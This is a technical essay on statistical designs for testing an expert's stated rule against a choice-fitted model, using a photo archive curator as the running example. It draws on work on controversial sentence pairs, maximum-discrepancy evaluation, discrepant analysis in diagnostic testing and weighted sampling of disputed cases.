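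The stronger test uses a condition gap of 0.9, so D can score at most 0.1 for condition, which means it is nearly ruined. The archive may hold few such photographs, and a ruling against D, like one against B, could come from the scanning threshold instead of the weights. If both photographs must score at least 0.4 for condition, the largest possible condition gap is 0.6. With an interest gap of 0.4, the margins are then 0.10 and −0.10. These are smaller, but the scanning threshold can no longer explain the ruling.

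If all the weights are positive, the two models can disagree only on pairs that involve a trade-off, where each photograph is better than the other on at least one feature. When one photograph is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one, no entry of d is negative and at least one is positive. The margin is the weighted sum of these entries, so it is positive for any positive weights, stated or fitted, and both models keep the same photograph.

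The exception is a choice-derived model with a negative weight, which a short record of choices can easily produce. Such a model may rank a photograph above one that is better on everything, and an expert's ruling on that pair is a quick test of whether the negative sign is real.

Undisputed pairs of this kind are still useful as checks. Golan and colleagues gave each participant 12 pairs in which one sentence was a scrambled copy of the other, and replaced the 21 people who got more than one wrong. A curator's surprising answer on an obvious pair wouldn't be grounds for replacing them, but it may point to fatigue, a mistyped score or a feature that neither model contains.

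### Changing one feature

A *minimal pair* differs in a single feature. By the argument above, two weighted sums with positive weights always rank such a pair the same way, so it can't distinguish the stated weights from the fitted ones, but it can expose a fault that both models share. For example, two photographs might have the same rarity and local interest scores but condition scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Both models keep the better-preserved one, by margins of 0.12 and 0.04. A curator who cares only whether a photograph will survive scanning would call the pair a tie.

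Changing one feature of one photograph in a disputed pair and asking again is a more useful way to find the cause of the dispute. For example, photograph J can be paired in turn with K, L and M, where all four are equally rare. J scores 0.95 for condition and 0.4 for interest, while K scores 0.35 for condition and 0.8 for interest. L matches K except that its condition score is 0.45, just above the suspected threshold. M matches L except that its interest score is 0.6.

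| Pair | Differences in condition, local interest | Stated weights keep | Fitted weights keep | Scanning threshold keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J, K | +0.6, −0.4 | J, by 0.10 | K, by 0.10 | J |
| J, L | +0.5, −0.4 | J, by 0.07 | L, by 0.11 | L |
| J, M | +0.5, −0.2 | J, by 0.11 | M, by 0.03 | M |

The two pairs differ only by a slight change in the condition of one photograph. The threshold predicts that this change will reverse the curator's choice, but neither set of weights does. A curator who keeps J over K and then L over J has behaved as the threshold predicts.

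The same approach works for experts who judge one case at a time. They see the case and its altered copy some time apart, and the test is whether their verdict changes. Ripple-down rules, a method of building expert systems, use a similar contrast to get a corrected rule from the expert.

One minimal change is enough only if the feature works the same way in every setting. Cousins and colleagues call a person's choices *noninteractive* if the response to two changes made together can be worked out from the responses to each change alone. Slovic's Broker A, who liked a high dividend yield only when profit margins were falling, would not meet this definition. If an interaction seems likely, the minimal change needs to be repeated with the other feature at a different level. The number of cases grows quickly, and in their simulations Cousins and colleagues let the treatment of each feature depend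 on at most one other.

### Designs that discriminate between models

The first two pairs in the table are weaker evidence for a threshold than they look, because a weighted sum with no threshold can give both answers. It keeps J over K if r, the weight of local interest relative to condition, is below 1.5, and it keeps L over J if r is above 1.25, so an r of 1.4 gives both. A weighted sum with that r is neither of the two models under test, but refitting could produce it.

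Statisticians worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to experts. In 1967 George Box and William Hill proposed choosing each new experiment by how much its result should reduce uncertainty about which of several models is right. In 1975 Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov published a criterion for two rival models that allows for refitting. Assume that one model is true and predicts η₁(x) for case x. The rival predicts η₂(x, θ), where θ stands for parameters that it can adjust. For a planned set of cases, compute

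T = minimum over θ of Σ (η₁(x) − η₂(x, θ))²

and choose the set with the largest T. The rival gets its best possible fit, and a good design is one where even the best fit is poor.

In the archive, this criterion separates two questions. The first is whether the curator uses the stated rule or some weighted sum. For this question, T is zero for every set of pairs, because the stated rule is itself a weighted sum and refitting can reproduce it. Rulings can only show what the weights are. The second question is whether the curator uses a threshold or a weighted sum, and some sets of pairs are much better than others for answering it. For example, no weighted sum can keep both J over K and M over J, because the first requires r to be below 1.5 and the second requires it to be above 2.5.

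The pair J and M would be easy to overlook because its fitted margin is only 0.03, which would put it far down a ranking by the smaller margin. Such rankings are good at finding pairs that separate the two models as they stand, but to test a third explanation, someone has to think of it and work out for which pairs it predicts a different answer.

### Controversial sentence pairs

In the best-known experiment of this kind with human judges, Golan and colleagues tested which of nine language models came closest to people's sense of how likely a sentence is. The models ranged from one based on counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2, a neural network from 2019. In each trial, a participant saw two eight-word sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter. One hundred native English speakers took part, in ten groups of ten, and each group saw its own set of pairs.

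The researchers began with randomly paired sentences from Reddit comments, which did not separate the models. The nine models tended to score the same sentence higher in each pair, and they did not differ significantly in how well they predicted people's choices. Even the table of two-word counts predicted those choices quite well.

They then searched collections of real sentences for *controversial pairs*, in which one model rated only the first sentence as fairly probable and another model only the second. For example, GPT-2 rated "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more probable than a sentence about what causes rust, but all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. On these pairs, GPT-2 predicted people's choices better than every other model except RoBERTa, another neural network. Six of the nine models predicted a participant's choices significantly less well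 than the other participants' choices did. The controversial pairs separated the models better than random pairs did, even though each participant saw nine random pairs and only eight controversial pairs that targeted any given model.

A third set consisted of synthetic sentences. The program started from a real sentence and replaced one word at a time, choosing from a vocabulary of 29,157 words. Each replacement had to lower the sentence's probability under one model while keeping its probability under the other at least as high as the original's. The program reversed the two models' roles to produce the second sentence of each pair. These pairs separated the models even further, and the three weakest scored well below chance.

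People also compared synthetic sentences with the real ones they came from. They systematically preferred the real sentence, even when a model rated the synthetic one at least as highly, so all nine models predicted their choices worse than chance. This method can find a fault that several models share by using one model to alter a case that another still rates highly, then checking whether people agree with that rating.

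The method still matters because it can find useful pairs without correct answers, though the models are old and their ranking is no longer very important. At least nine of the ten judges agreed on 52% of the random pairs but on only 37% of the controversial real ones. A ruling on a controversial pair separates the models better, but it is also more likely to reflect taste or chance, which is a risk for anyone relying on a single expert.

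### Maximum-discrepancy competition

Golan and colleagues compare their procedure to an older one for models of image quality. In 2008 Zhou Wang and Eero Simoncelli proposed finding two images that one model scores equally and the other scores as differently as possible, then asking people whether they could see the difference. For the archive, that means a pair like d = (0, +0.6, −0.9), where the stated weights give an exact tie and the fitted weights score the second photograph 0.30 higher. If the curator prefers the second photograph every time, the stated weights are wrong. A single forced choice proves little, because a curator with no preference still has to pick one.

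Later versions drop the requirement that one model be indifferent and look for the largest disagreement. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to rank eight language models. For each pair of models, a program chose the instructions that produced the least similar answers, penalizing instructions too similar to those already chosen. People then picked the better answer or declared a tie. Feng and colleagues note that a tie can mean both answers are good or both are bad in different ways. In the archive, those would be "keep both" and "keep neither", and it's worth recording which one the curator means.

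More recently, *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to ten *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers as a substitute for human preferences. The study put all the scores on the same scale and, for each of the 45 pairs of models, selected the ten pairs of answers with the largest |M₁ − M₂|, where M₁ and M₂ are the two models' margins. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the resulting 450 cases. The best reward model agreed with the judge on 92% of its cases and the worst on 25%.

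Luo and colleagues also repeated the exercise five times with fresh questions. The ranking hardly changed, whereas rankings from the same number of randomly chosen pairs varied considerably. On 200 of the selected cases, the majority view of three researchers matched the judge 94.5% of the time, so these cases were evidently not difficult for people, unlike Golan's controversial sentences. This is probably because some of the reward models were badly wrong, and a large disagreement with a bad model often has an obvious answer. If the curator's two models are both reasonable, their largest disagreements could be hard to judge.

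Like a score based on probabilities, their formula can pick pairs on which the models agree. For example, a pair of photographs with d = (0, +1, −0.2) has margins of 0.26 and 0.02. These are as far apart as the margins for A and B, but both models keep the first photograph. Luo and colleagues count a ruling only when it favours one model over the other, so a ruling on this pair would be wasted.

### Cases outside the expert's experience

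A program that invents cases can produce even odder ones than those near the top of a ranked list. One sentence that GPT-2 preferred was "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope". The equivalent in the archive would be a unique view of the town hall that is too faded to make out. A curator who has never had to decide about such a photograph may make up a policy on the spot to rule on it.

Consistent answers don't remove this worry. Golan's judges agreed more often on synthetic pairs than on random real ones, and at least nine in ten agreed on 60% of the synthetic pairs. But Golan and colleagues acknowledge that when the two sentences are broken in different ways, people may be making a different kind of judgement from the one they make about normal sentences.

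The search should start with real pairs. The archive has nearly half a million, and requiring rarity scores to be within 0.05 of each other instead of identical will make many more of them usable. If no real pair fits, the next option is to change one feature of a real photograph on paper, within the range the collection covers. The curator should be able to answer "this wouldn't happen" about an invented case. Before anyone changes a rule because of an invented case, a real case should confirm it.

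Selection can also be spread out so that odd starting points don't dominate. Golan and colleagues found that less probable sentences tended to produce the most controversial results, so for each pair of models they chose ten starting sentences that covered the range from improbable to probable.

Usable cases are much harder to find in some subjects than in others. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which language models choose an option to point a listener to a target. Two accounts of a good choice, the best match to the target and the best clue for the listener, differed on 38% of candidate items about size but on under 4% of items about whether things are man-made. The paper selected a balanced set of 1,000 items from 200,000 candidates by a declared rule that ignored how any model performed, and it published the distribution it had selected from. Someone checking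 an expert should do the same, so that others can see how unusual the chosen cases are.

### Near ties

A pair can also be too similar to judge. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that needs to learn how fast its owner wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better would halve the range, which in theory rules out the most possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

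Bıyık and colleagues traced the problem to a popular method called *volume removal*, which picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most hypotheses. They proved that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score. The method favors questions whose answers the program can't predict, and it can't predict which of two identical options someone will choose. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped before finding such a question.

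Their remedy is information gain, the measure behind Bayesian selection in Keswani's simulations. It gives a question a low score if the person would be unsure of the answer. If the curator's two models are equally likely to be right beforehand, a ruling on C and D provides about 0.27 bits, and a ruling on A and B about 0.19. A full bit would settle which model is right. A ruling on a pair to which the models give probabilities of 51% and 49% provides less than a thousandth of a bit, even though the pair is disputed.

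The researchers tested the idea on 15 people with two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions of each type in mixed order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the program learned from those questions.

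For a check on an expert, the practical version is to require a minimum margin for both models and offer an "about equal" answer for pairs that turn out close anyway. In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, adding that answer reduced the number of wrong choices. They also suggest favouring pairs in which one feature differs much more than the rest, since these may be easier to understand, though they tested this only on simulated people. A disputed pair has to differ on at least two features, which limits how much one feature can dominate.

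### Preferences that change when the second case appears

People sometimes prefer one of two options when they see each alone and the other when they see both together. *The evaluability hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) reports an example with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 if it was the smaller and $20 if it was the larger, but people who saw both offered more for the larger.

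Hsee explains this by how easily people can judge a feature in isolation. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see another one beside it. The effect can even lead people to value a larger set less than a smaller one. In Hsee (1998), people who saw one set of dinnerware at a time judged 24 intact pieces more favourably than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, and the preference reversed when the sets were side by side. A review by Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein covers many studies with similar reversals.

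Damage to a photograph, like the torn cover, is easy to judge on its own, while rarity, like the number of entries, is easier to judge by comparison. A curator who examines one donated photograph at a time may therefore give condition more weight than when choosing between two. If the choice-derived model comes from decisions about single photographs and the rulings come from pairs, the rulings may count against the model only because the format has changed.

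The main remedy is to present cases as the expert will meet them in practice. Pairs are right if the archive decides which of two photographs to keep, but if the finished tool will judge donations as they arrive, at least some of the rulings should be on single photographs. Adding context also makes hard features easier to judge, for example by noting that a rarity score of 0.6 is higher than that of four-fifths of the collection. If a preference still reverses between formats, neither format is automatically correct, and the reversal should be recorded as a finding about the curator.

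### When the expert can't choose

A forced choice turns indecision into what looks like a preference. Flanigan and Si reread 20 interviews in which people talked through three choices between kidney patients. They found signs of indecision in 18 of them, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard. That count is generous because it includes any hedging or self-correction, which are common when people think aloud. Still, one participant said of a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". A record of clicks would show only which patient got the kidney.

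The damage depends on what people do when they can't decide. Flanigan and Si simulated people who flipped a coin, people who fell back on their most important feature, and people who favoured whichever patient resembled themselves. The errors in the learned weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. In 38 of 40 runs, the learned weights overstated how much people who fell back on their top feature cared about it. The decisions made with those weights were much less affected, losing at most 2.6% of the available value on average, but 17% to 39% in the worst single case.

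This matters more for comparing two models than for prediction. Suppose the curator's stated weights are accurate, but the curator decides hard choices by rarity alone. The fitted weights will give rarity too much weight and appear to contradict the stated ones. More forced choices would strengthen this false result.

The remedy is to let the expert say "I can't decide" and to learn from that answer. In a simulation with a moderate amount of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 for a program that learned from undecided answers, 0.16 for one that received ideal forced choices, and 0.34 for one that discarded undecided answers. Discarding them, the obvious approach, gave the largest error because the pairs that people can't decide show where their priorities balance.

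Separating "these are equally good" from "I'm torn" made almost no difference to how fast the program learned. But the distinction matters for explaining a dispute, because the first answer suggests an unhelpful pair and the second may reflect a real conflict between the curator's principles. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, whereas a busy expert might report indecision to avoid thinking. It's therefore sensible to follow that answer by asking which photograph they would keep if they had to, and to store both answers.

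### Preferences about the whole collection

Pairwise comparisons can't capture every preference. Suppose two places are left on the shelf, and the curator wants one photograph of the harbour and one of the market, but would slightly prefer the harbour if only one could be shown. We ask separately, for each place, whether it should go to the harbour or the market. Without knowing what will fill the other place, the curator leans towards the harbour both times. A model fitted to those answers fills both places with photographs of the harbour instead of choosing one of each.

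Flanigan and Si work through an example with this structure. They also prove that if a wish about the overall result favors neither option in any single comparison, no number of comparisons can reveal how much it matters. The curator's two models score photographs one at a time, so both would miss such a wish, and it would never appear as a dispute.

Whoever runs the check can catch it by changing the question. They can show the curator a dozen photographs and ask which six to keep, or say what the archive has already kept before asking about a pair. Flanigan and Si propose first asking the person to describe in their own words how the rule should and shouldn't behave, then using that description to interpret every comparison. They haven't tried this with people yet.

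## Dividing a limited number of rulings

Suppose the curator agrees to give 200 rulings. The archive has a pool of 10,000 pairs that resemble the choices it expects to face, and the two models disagree on 1,200 of them. A reasonable plan is to use 120 rulings on disputed pairs, 40 on agreed pairs and 40 on pairs the curator has already judged. Disputed pairs get the largest share because only they can show which model is better, but measuring how good either model is also requires rulings on other pairs.

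### The accuracy gap

Call a model right about a pair if its answer matches the curator's ruling. Give each pair a value D, which is +1 if only the choice-derived model is right, −1 if only the rule-derived model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of D over the whole pool is the *accuracy gap*, the difference between the two models' accuracies. On an agreed pair both models are right or both are wrong, so D is 0 and the pair cancels. That leaves

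accuracy gap = ρ × (q_C − q_R)

where ρ is the dispute rate, and q_C and q_R are the shares of disputed pairs on which the choice-derived and rule-derived models are right. If the curator never calls a tie, q_R is 1 − q_C. A tie counts for neither model.

Here ρ is known exactly: it is 1,200/10,000, or 0.12. Now draw 120 of the 1,200 disputed pairs at random, and suppose the curator sides with the choice-derived model on 78. Then q_C is 0.65, and the gap is 0.12 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.036. The choice-derived model is right about 3.6 percentage points more often. The standard error is

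2ρ × √(q_C(1 − q_C)/n) = 0.24 × √(0.65 × 0.35/120) ≈ 0.010

so the true gap probably lies between about 0.016 and 0.056.

If the 120 pairs came from the whole pool instead, only about 14 would be disputed, and the other 106 would add nothing to the comparison. The standard error would be √((0.12 − 0.036²)/120), or about 0.031. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of rulings, so matching the precision of the first plan would take roughly nine times as many rulings, or nearly 1,100.

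*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proves the general version of this result for a company deciding whether to replace one deployed model with another. Labelling only disagreements cuts the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ρ, which is 8.3 for the archive. In replays of recorded data where some labels were necessary, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling every case. Under the formula, the accuracy gap can never exceed ρ. If the curator's two models differed on only 1% of pairs, an archive that would accept a one-point difference in accuracy could choose between them without any rulings.

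In a comparison of two models, the cases they agree on cancel only if the answer is all that matters. If the archive also wants reliable probabilities, one model may still be better than the other when both keep the same photograph. If losing some photographs would be worse than losing others, the archive can weight each disputed pair in proportion to the damage, and the agreed pairs still cancel.

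Statisticians have used the same cancellation since 1947, when Quinn McNemar published a test for comparing two methods on the same cases. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains it with an example of 20 problems. The new method alone is right on eight, the old method alone is right on one, and the two are both right or both wrong on the other 11. The accuracy gap is (8 − 1)/20, or 0.35. The test uses only the nine problems where one method is right and the other wrong, and calculates the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as eight to one, which is about 4%. For the curator's split of 78 to 42, the probability is about 0.1%.

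### What disputed cases leave out

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, has dealt with the same arithmetic. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes an invented study of 220 people. Each person takes a new test and an old one, and a third, authoritative test shows who has the condition.

| Cases | Number | New test right | Old test right |
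|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Agreed | 211 | 204 | 204 |
| All | 220 | 212 | 205 |

In the nine disputed cases, the new test makes one error and the old test makes eight, which gives the correct difference between their error rates, 7 in 220. Both tests are also wrong about seven people on whom they agree, so the new test makes eight errors in total and the old test makes 15. Someone who saw only the disputed cases might wrongly conclude that the new test makes an eighth as many errors as the old one.

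Checking the disputed cases shows exactly how many more cases one test gets right overall, here seven. The guidance is therefore too strong on overall accuracy when it states that checking disputes can show which test is right more often but not how much more. The statement is correct for the ratio of the error rates, and for accuracy among people with the condition or among people without it, because these require knowing the truth about the cases on which the tests agree.

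A score on disputed cases is also a poor guide to ordinary performance. The choice-derived model is right in 65% of the archive's disputes, but its accuracy over the whole pool could be anywhere from about 8% to 96%, depending on how often it is right on the agreed pairs. The same caution applies to a test set built largely from disputes. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a speaker-classification benchmark that deliberately includes many cases where the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet contradicted the original labels. The paper warns readers about Claude's score because Claude's answers helped select the questions.

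### Discrepant analysis

Medical laboratories spent years making a mistake that an archive could easily repeat. It grew out of a real problem with how they checked new tests for chlamydia. They compared the tests with *culture*, growing the bacteria from a specimen. Culture misses some infections, so a new test that found them appeared to be raising false alarms. Errors in the reference method can greatly distort a test's measured accuracy. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a hypothetical test that finds 98% of infections but appears to find only 67%.

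The usual remedy was *discrepant analysis*. The laboratory ran both tests on every specimen, ran a third test only where the first two disagreed, corrected the culture results to match the third test, and recalculated the new test's accuracy. These corrections can only turn disagreements into agreements. Where the new test and culture were both wrong, the error stays in the data and counts as a success for the new test.

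*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) uses results from 324 people at clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an immunoassay, which detects the bacteria's proteins, and the third test was PCR, which detects their DNA. The new test and culture disagreed on ten people. Seven were positive only on the new test, and PCR confirmed four of them. Three were positive only on culture, and PCR rejected one of them. The table shows the new test's *sensitivity*, the share of infected people it finds, under different definitions of "infected". It also shows the average result if the laboratory had settled the ten disagreements by tossing a coin.

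| How the study decides who is infected | Infected | Found by the new test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture alone | 23 | 20 | 0.870 |
| Culture, with PCR settling disputes | 26 | 24 | 0.923 |
| Culture, with a coin settling disputes | 25 | 23.5 | 0.940 |
| Positive on either culture or PCR | 29 | 24 | 0.828 |

Settling the disagreements with a coin makes the new test look better than settling them with PCR. On average, the coin turns half of the seven apparent false alarms into correct positives and half of the three apparent misses into correct negatives. The FDA makes the same point with its own example, in which a coin would raise the apparent agreement between the two tests from 95.9% to about 98%.

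The last row of the table uses a *composite standard*, which Alonzo and Pepe recommend because it doesn't depend on the new test's results. It requires PCR on every culture-negative specimen, including 294 that were negative on both original tests. Two of those 294 were positive on PCR. The sensitivity would have been 0.889 if none had been positive, and 0.667 if nine (3%) had been. When the tests agree on many cases, even a small error rate among those cases can change the estimate substantially.

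*Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* defended discrepant analysis, arguing that, under realistic conditions for chlamydia tests, the bias in *specificity*, the share of uninfected people a test clears, was small and usually less than the bias from relying on culture. The defence was weaker for sensitivity. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected even the claim about specificity. Hawkins and colleagues show that either the original figure or the corrected one can be closer to the truth, depending on where culture's errors occur. A laboratory that has checked only the disputed results therefore can't tell which figure is closer.

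The FDA advises against revising the original results in this way. It says that unbiased estimates of sensitivity and specificity require an authoritative third test, which the laboratory must also apply to at least some of the agreed cases. It accepts, for example, checking every disputed case and a random sample of agreed ones. Laboratories can still investigate disputes to learn why they happened. The *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports extra tests on disputed specimens but leaves its accuracy figures unchanged.

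The same bias has appeared in AI research. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) checked a classifier against human labels and at first reviewed only the labels that contradicted the classifier. For the cases the classifier flagged most strictly, this gave a precision of 0.950, meaning that 95% of the flags seemed correct. The researchers then added a second annotator and committed in advance to reviewing every disagreement among the two annotators and the classifier. Precision fell to 0.900. These figures are based on only 40 cases, so the drop amounts to two cases, but it is in the direction expected from the medical studies.

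When people disagree, the majority can be wrong too. In *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026), three readers decided whether texts described research, then met to settle the 152 texts they had disagreed on. Only one reader had called 84 of these texts research, and the group overruled the majority on 46 of them. That raises doubts about the texts that all three had rejected, but the group didn't review any of the 499 texts on which the readers had agreed about whether they described research. The readers could also see the first labels while they deliberated, which makes the reversals harder to interpret.

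The archive would be doing the equivalent of discrepant analysis if it replaced the disputed answers with the curator's rulings and accepted all the agreed ones. The choice-derived model would then appear to be right on the 8,800 agreed pairs and 780 of the disputed ones, or 95.8% of the pool. The archive would be reporting the highest accuracy consistent with a 65% win rate on disputes as if it were the actual accuracy.

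### Auditing the agreed cases

Suppose the curator rules on 40 randomly chosen agreed pairs and confirms the models' answer every time. If the true error rate among agreed pairs were p, the chance of seeing no errors in 40 would be (1 − p)^40. That chance falls to 5% when p is 7.2%, so the error rate could still be about 7%. That would mean some 640 hidden errors among the 8,800 agreed pairs, which is more than half the number of disputes.

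| Agreed pairs checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Hidden errors among 8,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | about 640 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 260 |
| 149 | 2.0% | about 180 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 90 |

One error in the 40 rulings would raise the highest plausible error rate to about 11%, or 1,000 pairs. Given the observed win rate on disputes, 40 rulings with no errors imply that the choice-derived model's accuracy is between about 89% and 96%. The rule-derived model's accuracy is 3.6 points lower throughout that range.

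To estimate accuracy from both samples, each ruling must be weighted by the number of pairs it represents. A ruling on a disputed pair represents 1,200/120 = 10 pairs, and a ruling on an agreed pair represents 8,800/40 = 220. A single ruling that both models are wrong on an agreed pair therefore lowers the estimated accuracy of each by 2.2 percentage points.

The best way to divide the rulings depends on what the archive wants to know. The next table compares four ways to divide the 160 rulings that remain after 40 are set aside for repeats, assuming that 3% of agreed pairs are wrong.

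| Disputed pairs | Agreed pairs | Standard error of the gap | Standard error of the choice-derived model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 80 | 80 | 0.013 | 0.018 |
| 44 | 116 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 160 drawn from the whole pool | | 0.027 | 0.020 |

The plan of 120 and 40 is good for choosing between the models but worse than a plain random sample for measuring how accurate the chosen model is. An archive that has already chosen a model and wants to know whether to trust it should use most of its rulings on agreed pairs. If it wants both to choose a model and to measure its accuracy, an even split estimates the gap between the models only slightly less precisely.

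Hawkins and colleagues show how many checks such a sample can save. In their hypothetical example, a laboratory gives 3,000 specimens a new test and an imperfect older one. It then sends 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results to a perfect third test. Those 800 checks measure the new test's sensitivity as precisely as about 1,450 checks on specimens chosen without regard to the first two results. The formulas assume that the third test is never wrong, which is not a safe assumption for a curator's rulings.

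Their division also separates cases where both tests are positive from cases where both are negative. An archive that judges photographs one at a time should do the same, because throwing out a photograph that both models wrongly reject may be irreversible, while keeping one that both wrongly accept only wastes shelf space.

### Top-ranked disputes and selection probabilities

The 120 disputed pairs have to be drawn at random because the highest-ranked pairs, though the most useful for understanding why the models differ, don't represent the others. Suppose a curator would favor the choice-derived model in 80% of the 200 disputes with the largest margins and in 62% of the other 1,000. That is 780 of the 1,200 overall, or 65%. Ruling only on the top 200 would give an estimated gap of 0.12 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.072, twice the true figure of 0.036. Adding more rulings from the top of the list would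 not correct this error.

The repair is to give every disputed pair a known chance of selection and weight each ruling by the inverse of that chance:

estimated gap = (1/N) × Σ D/π

Here N is the size of the pool, π is the probability that the selection procedure would pick the pair, and the sum runs over the disputed pairs on which the curator has ruled. Suppose the archive draws 50 pairs from the top 200, so that π is 1/4, and 50 from the other 1,000, so that π is 1/20. The choice-derived model wins 40 and loses 10 in the top group, and wins 31 and loses 19 in the other. The estimated gap is

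(4 × (40 − 10) + 20 × (31 − 19)) / 10,000 = (120 + 240) / 10,000 = 0.036

Without weights, the model's 71 wins out of 100 would suggest a gap of 0.050.

Weighting removes the bias, but selecting more top-ranked pairs still increases the standard error, which is 0.014 in this example, compared with 0.011 for 100 disputed pairs drawn evenly. That loss of precision may be acceptable if the archive also wants many strong disputes to study. Weighting can't correct for pairs that had no chance of selection, because they have no rulings to weight.

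The selection probability must not depend on how the curator will rule. Balachandran gives the example of a team that queues a case for review after a user complains about the outcome. In the archive, the equivalent would be sending the curator a pair because a historian protested the loss of a photograph. Such pairs deserve attention, but they have to stay out of the estimate. The team can safely base the probability on a score computed from the models or the photographs. Balachandran proves that an unreliable score wastes labels but does not invalidate the result, as long as every disputed case keeps some minimum chance of selection.

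The minimum selection probability also matters in practice. If a pair with a selection probability of 1 in 1,000 comes up, it counts as 1,000 pairs and moves the estimated gap by 0.1, nearly three times the gap itself. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which choosing cases by a model's uncertainty gave much more variable estimates than choosing at random, because some selection probabilities were extreme.

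In some recent work on *active testing*, which means choosing cases to measure a model rather than train it, the selection probabilities change after every label. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses an estimator by Farquhar and colleagues that corrects for the unequal probabilities and the order of the draws. The corrected estimate and the plain average of a random sample are both unbiased, so the only reason to choose cases actively is to reduce variance. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) reports that weighted estimates vary a lot when there are few labels, which is when an archive would most like to use them. It also finds that choosing cases to compare the models is a much more efficient way to pick the best one than measuring each model separately. Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer had earlier designed selection probabilities for comparing exactly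 two models on a fixed budget, in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*.

Another way to get more from the same rulings is *prediction-powered inference*. It starts with a cheap guess about every case and uses a random sample of real labels to correct the guess:

estimate = average guess over all cases + average of (label − guess) over the labelled cases

Suppose a formula uses the margins to predict how likely the choice-derived model is to win each dispute. The predictions average 0.75 over all 1,200 disputes and 0.74 over the 120 on which the curator rules, but the model wins only 0.65 of those 120. The correction is 0.65 − 0.74 = −0.09, so the estimated win rate over all disputes is 0.75 − 0.09 = 0.66 and the gap is about 0.038. The predictions were far too high, but the estimate is still sound because it uses the curator's rulings to correct for that error.

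The guesses make the estimate more precise only if they correlate with the rulings. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) cites several analyses that find this correlation critical. The basic method also assumes that the labelled cases already exist, whereas *active inference* chooses which cases to label and combines the correction with selection weights. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) uses this combination to measure a model's error with a fixed number of labels. With 120 rulings and no evidence that margins predict the curator's choices, I would use a plain random draw. I would consider the more elaborate methods once a formula based on earlier rulings predicts later ones.

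### What the repeats are for

The remaining 40 rulings repeat disputed pairs, chosen at random from those the curator has already judged. Suppose the curator answers six of them (15%) differently the second time, which is within the range that Keswani and colleagues found for people judging kidney patients. If each ruling has the same independent chance e of being a slip, the rate of changed answers is r = 2e(1 − e), so e is about 8%.

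Slips shrink the measured gap, because they hand some of the better model's wins to the worse one. Under the same assumption, the gap without slips would be

observed gap / √(1 − 2r) = 0.036 / √0.7 ≈ 0.043

With only 40 repeats, the rate of changed answers could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Even if the observed gap were exact, that range would put the corrected gap between 0.039 and 0.056, so the archive should report the uncorrected figure first. Repeats also won't reveal a mistake the curator makes both times, and a curator who remembers the earlier answer will look more consistent than they are.

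Slips also complicate the audit of agreed pairs. If the curator slipped on 8% of them, 40 rulings would produce about three apparent errors even if both models were always right. Asking again about only the surprising rulings and keeping the second answers would be another case of discrepant analysis, because a slip that happened to match the models would never be reviewed. The archive can ask again to find out what happened, as long as it keeps the first rulings in the estimate or also asks again about a random sample of the unsurprising ones.

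### A second ruling or a new case

The archive could use spare rulings beyond those 40 for more repeats or for new pairs. Researchers first studied this choice for training data, where several people can label the same example. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis showed in 2008 that repeated labels can produce a better model when labels are noisy, especially if the examples to repeat are chosen carefully. Lin, Mausam and Weld replied in 2014 that a classifier often does better with one noisy label on each of many examples. They found that the better choice depends on the accuracy of the labellers, the size of the budget and how complicated a pattern the classifier can represent.

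The choice is simpler when comparing two fixed models, where ruling on new cases is better than ruling twice on the same ones. At a slip rate of 8%, ruling twice on 60 disputed pairs would give a standard error about 30% larger than ruling once on 120. The second ruling reduces the noise from slips, but most of the uncertainty comes from which pairs happened to be in the sample. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) also found, using human judgements of computer-generated text, that asking one person about each case identified the better model with the least labelling, whether the difference between the models was large or small.

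A second ruling on the same pair is more useful when a decision depends heavily on that pair alone. Before the archive adds an exception to the stated rule because of a single photograph, it should check that the curator would decide the same way a week later.

### Batches and stopping

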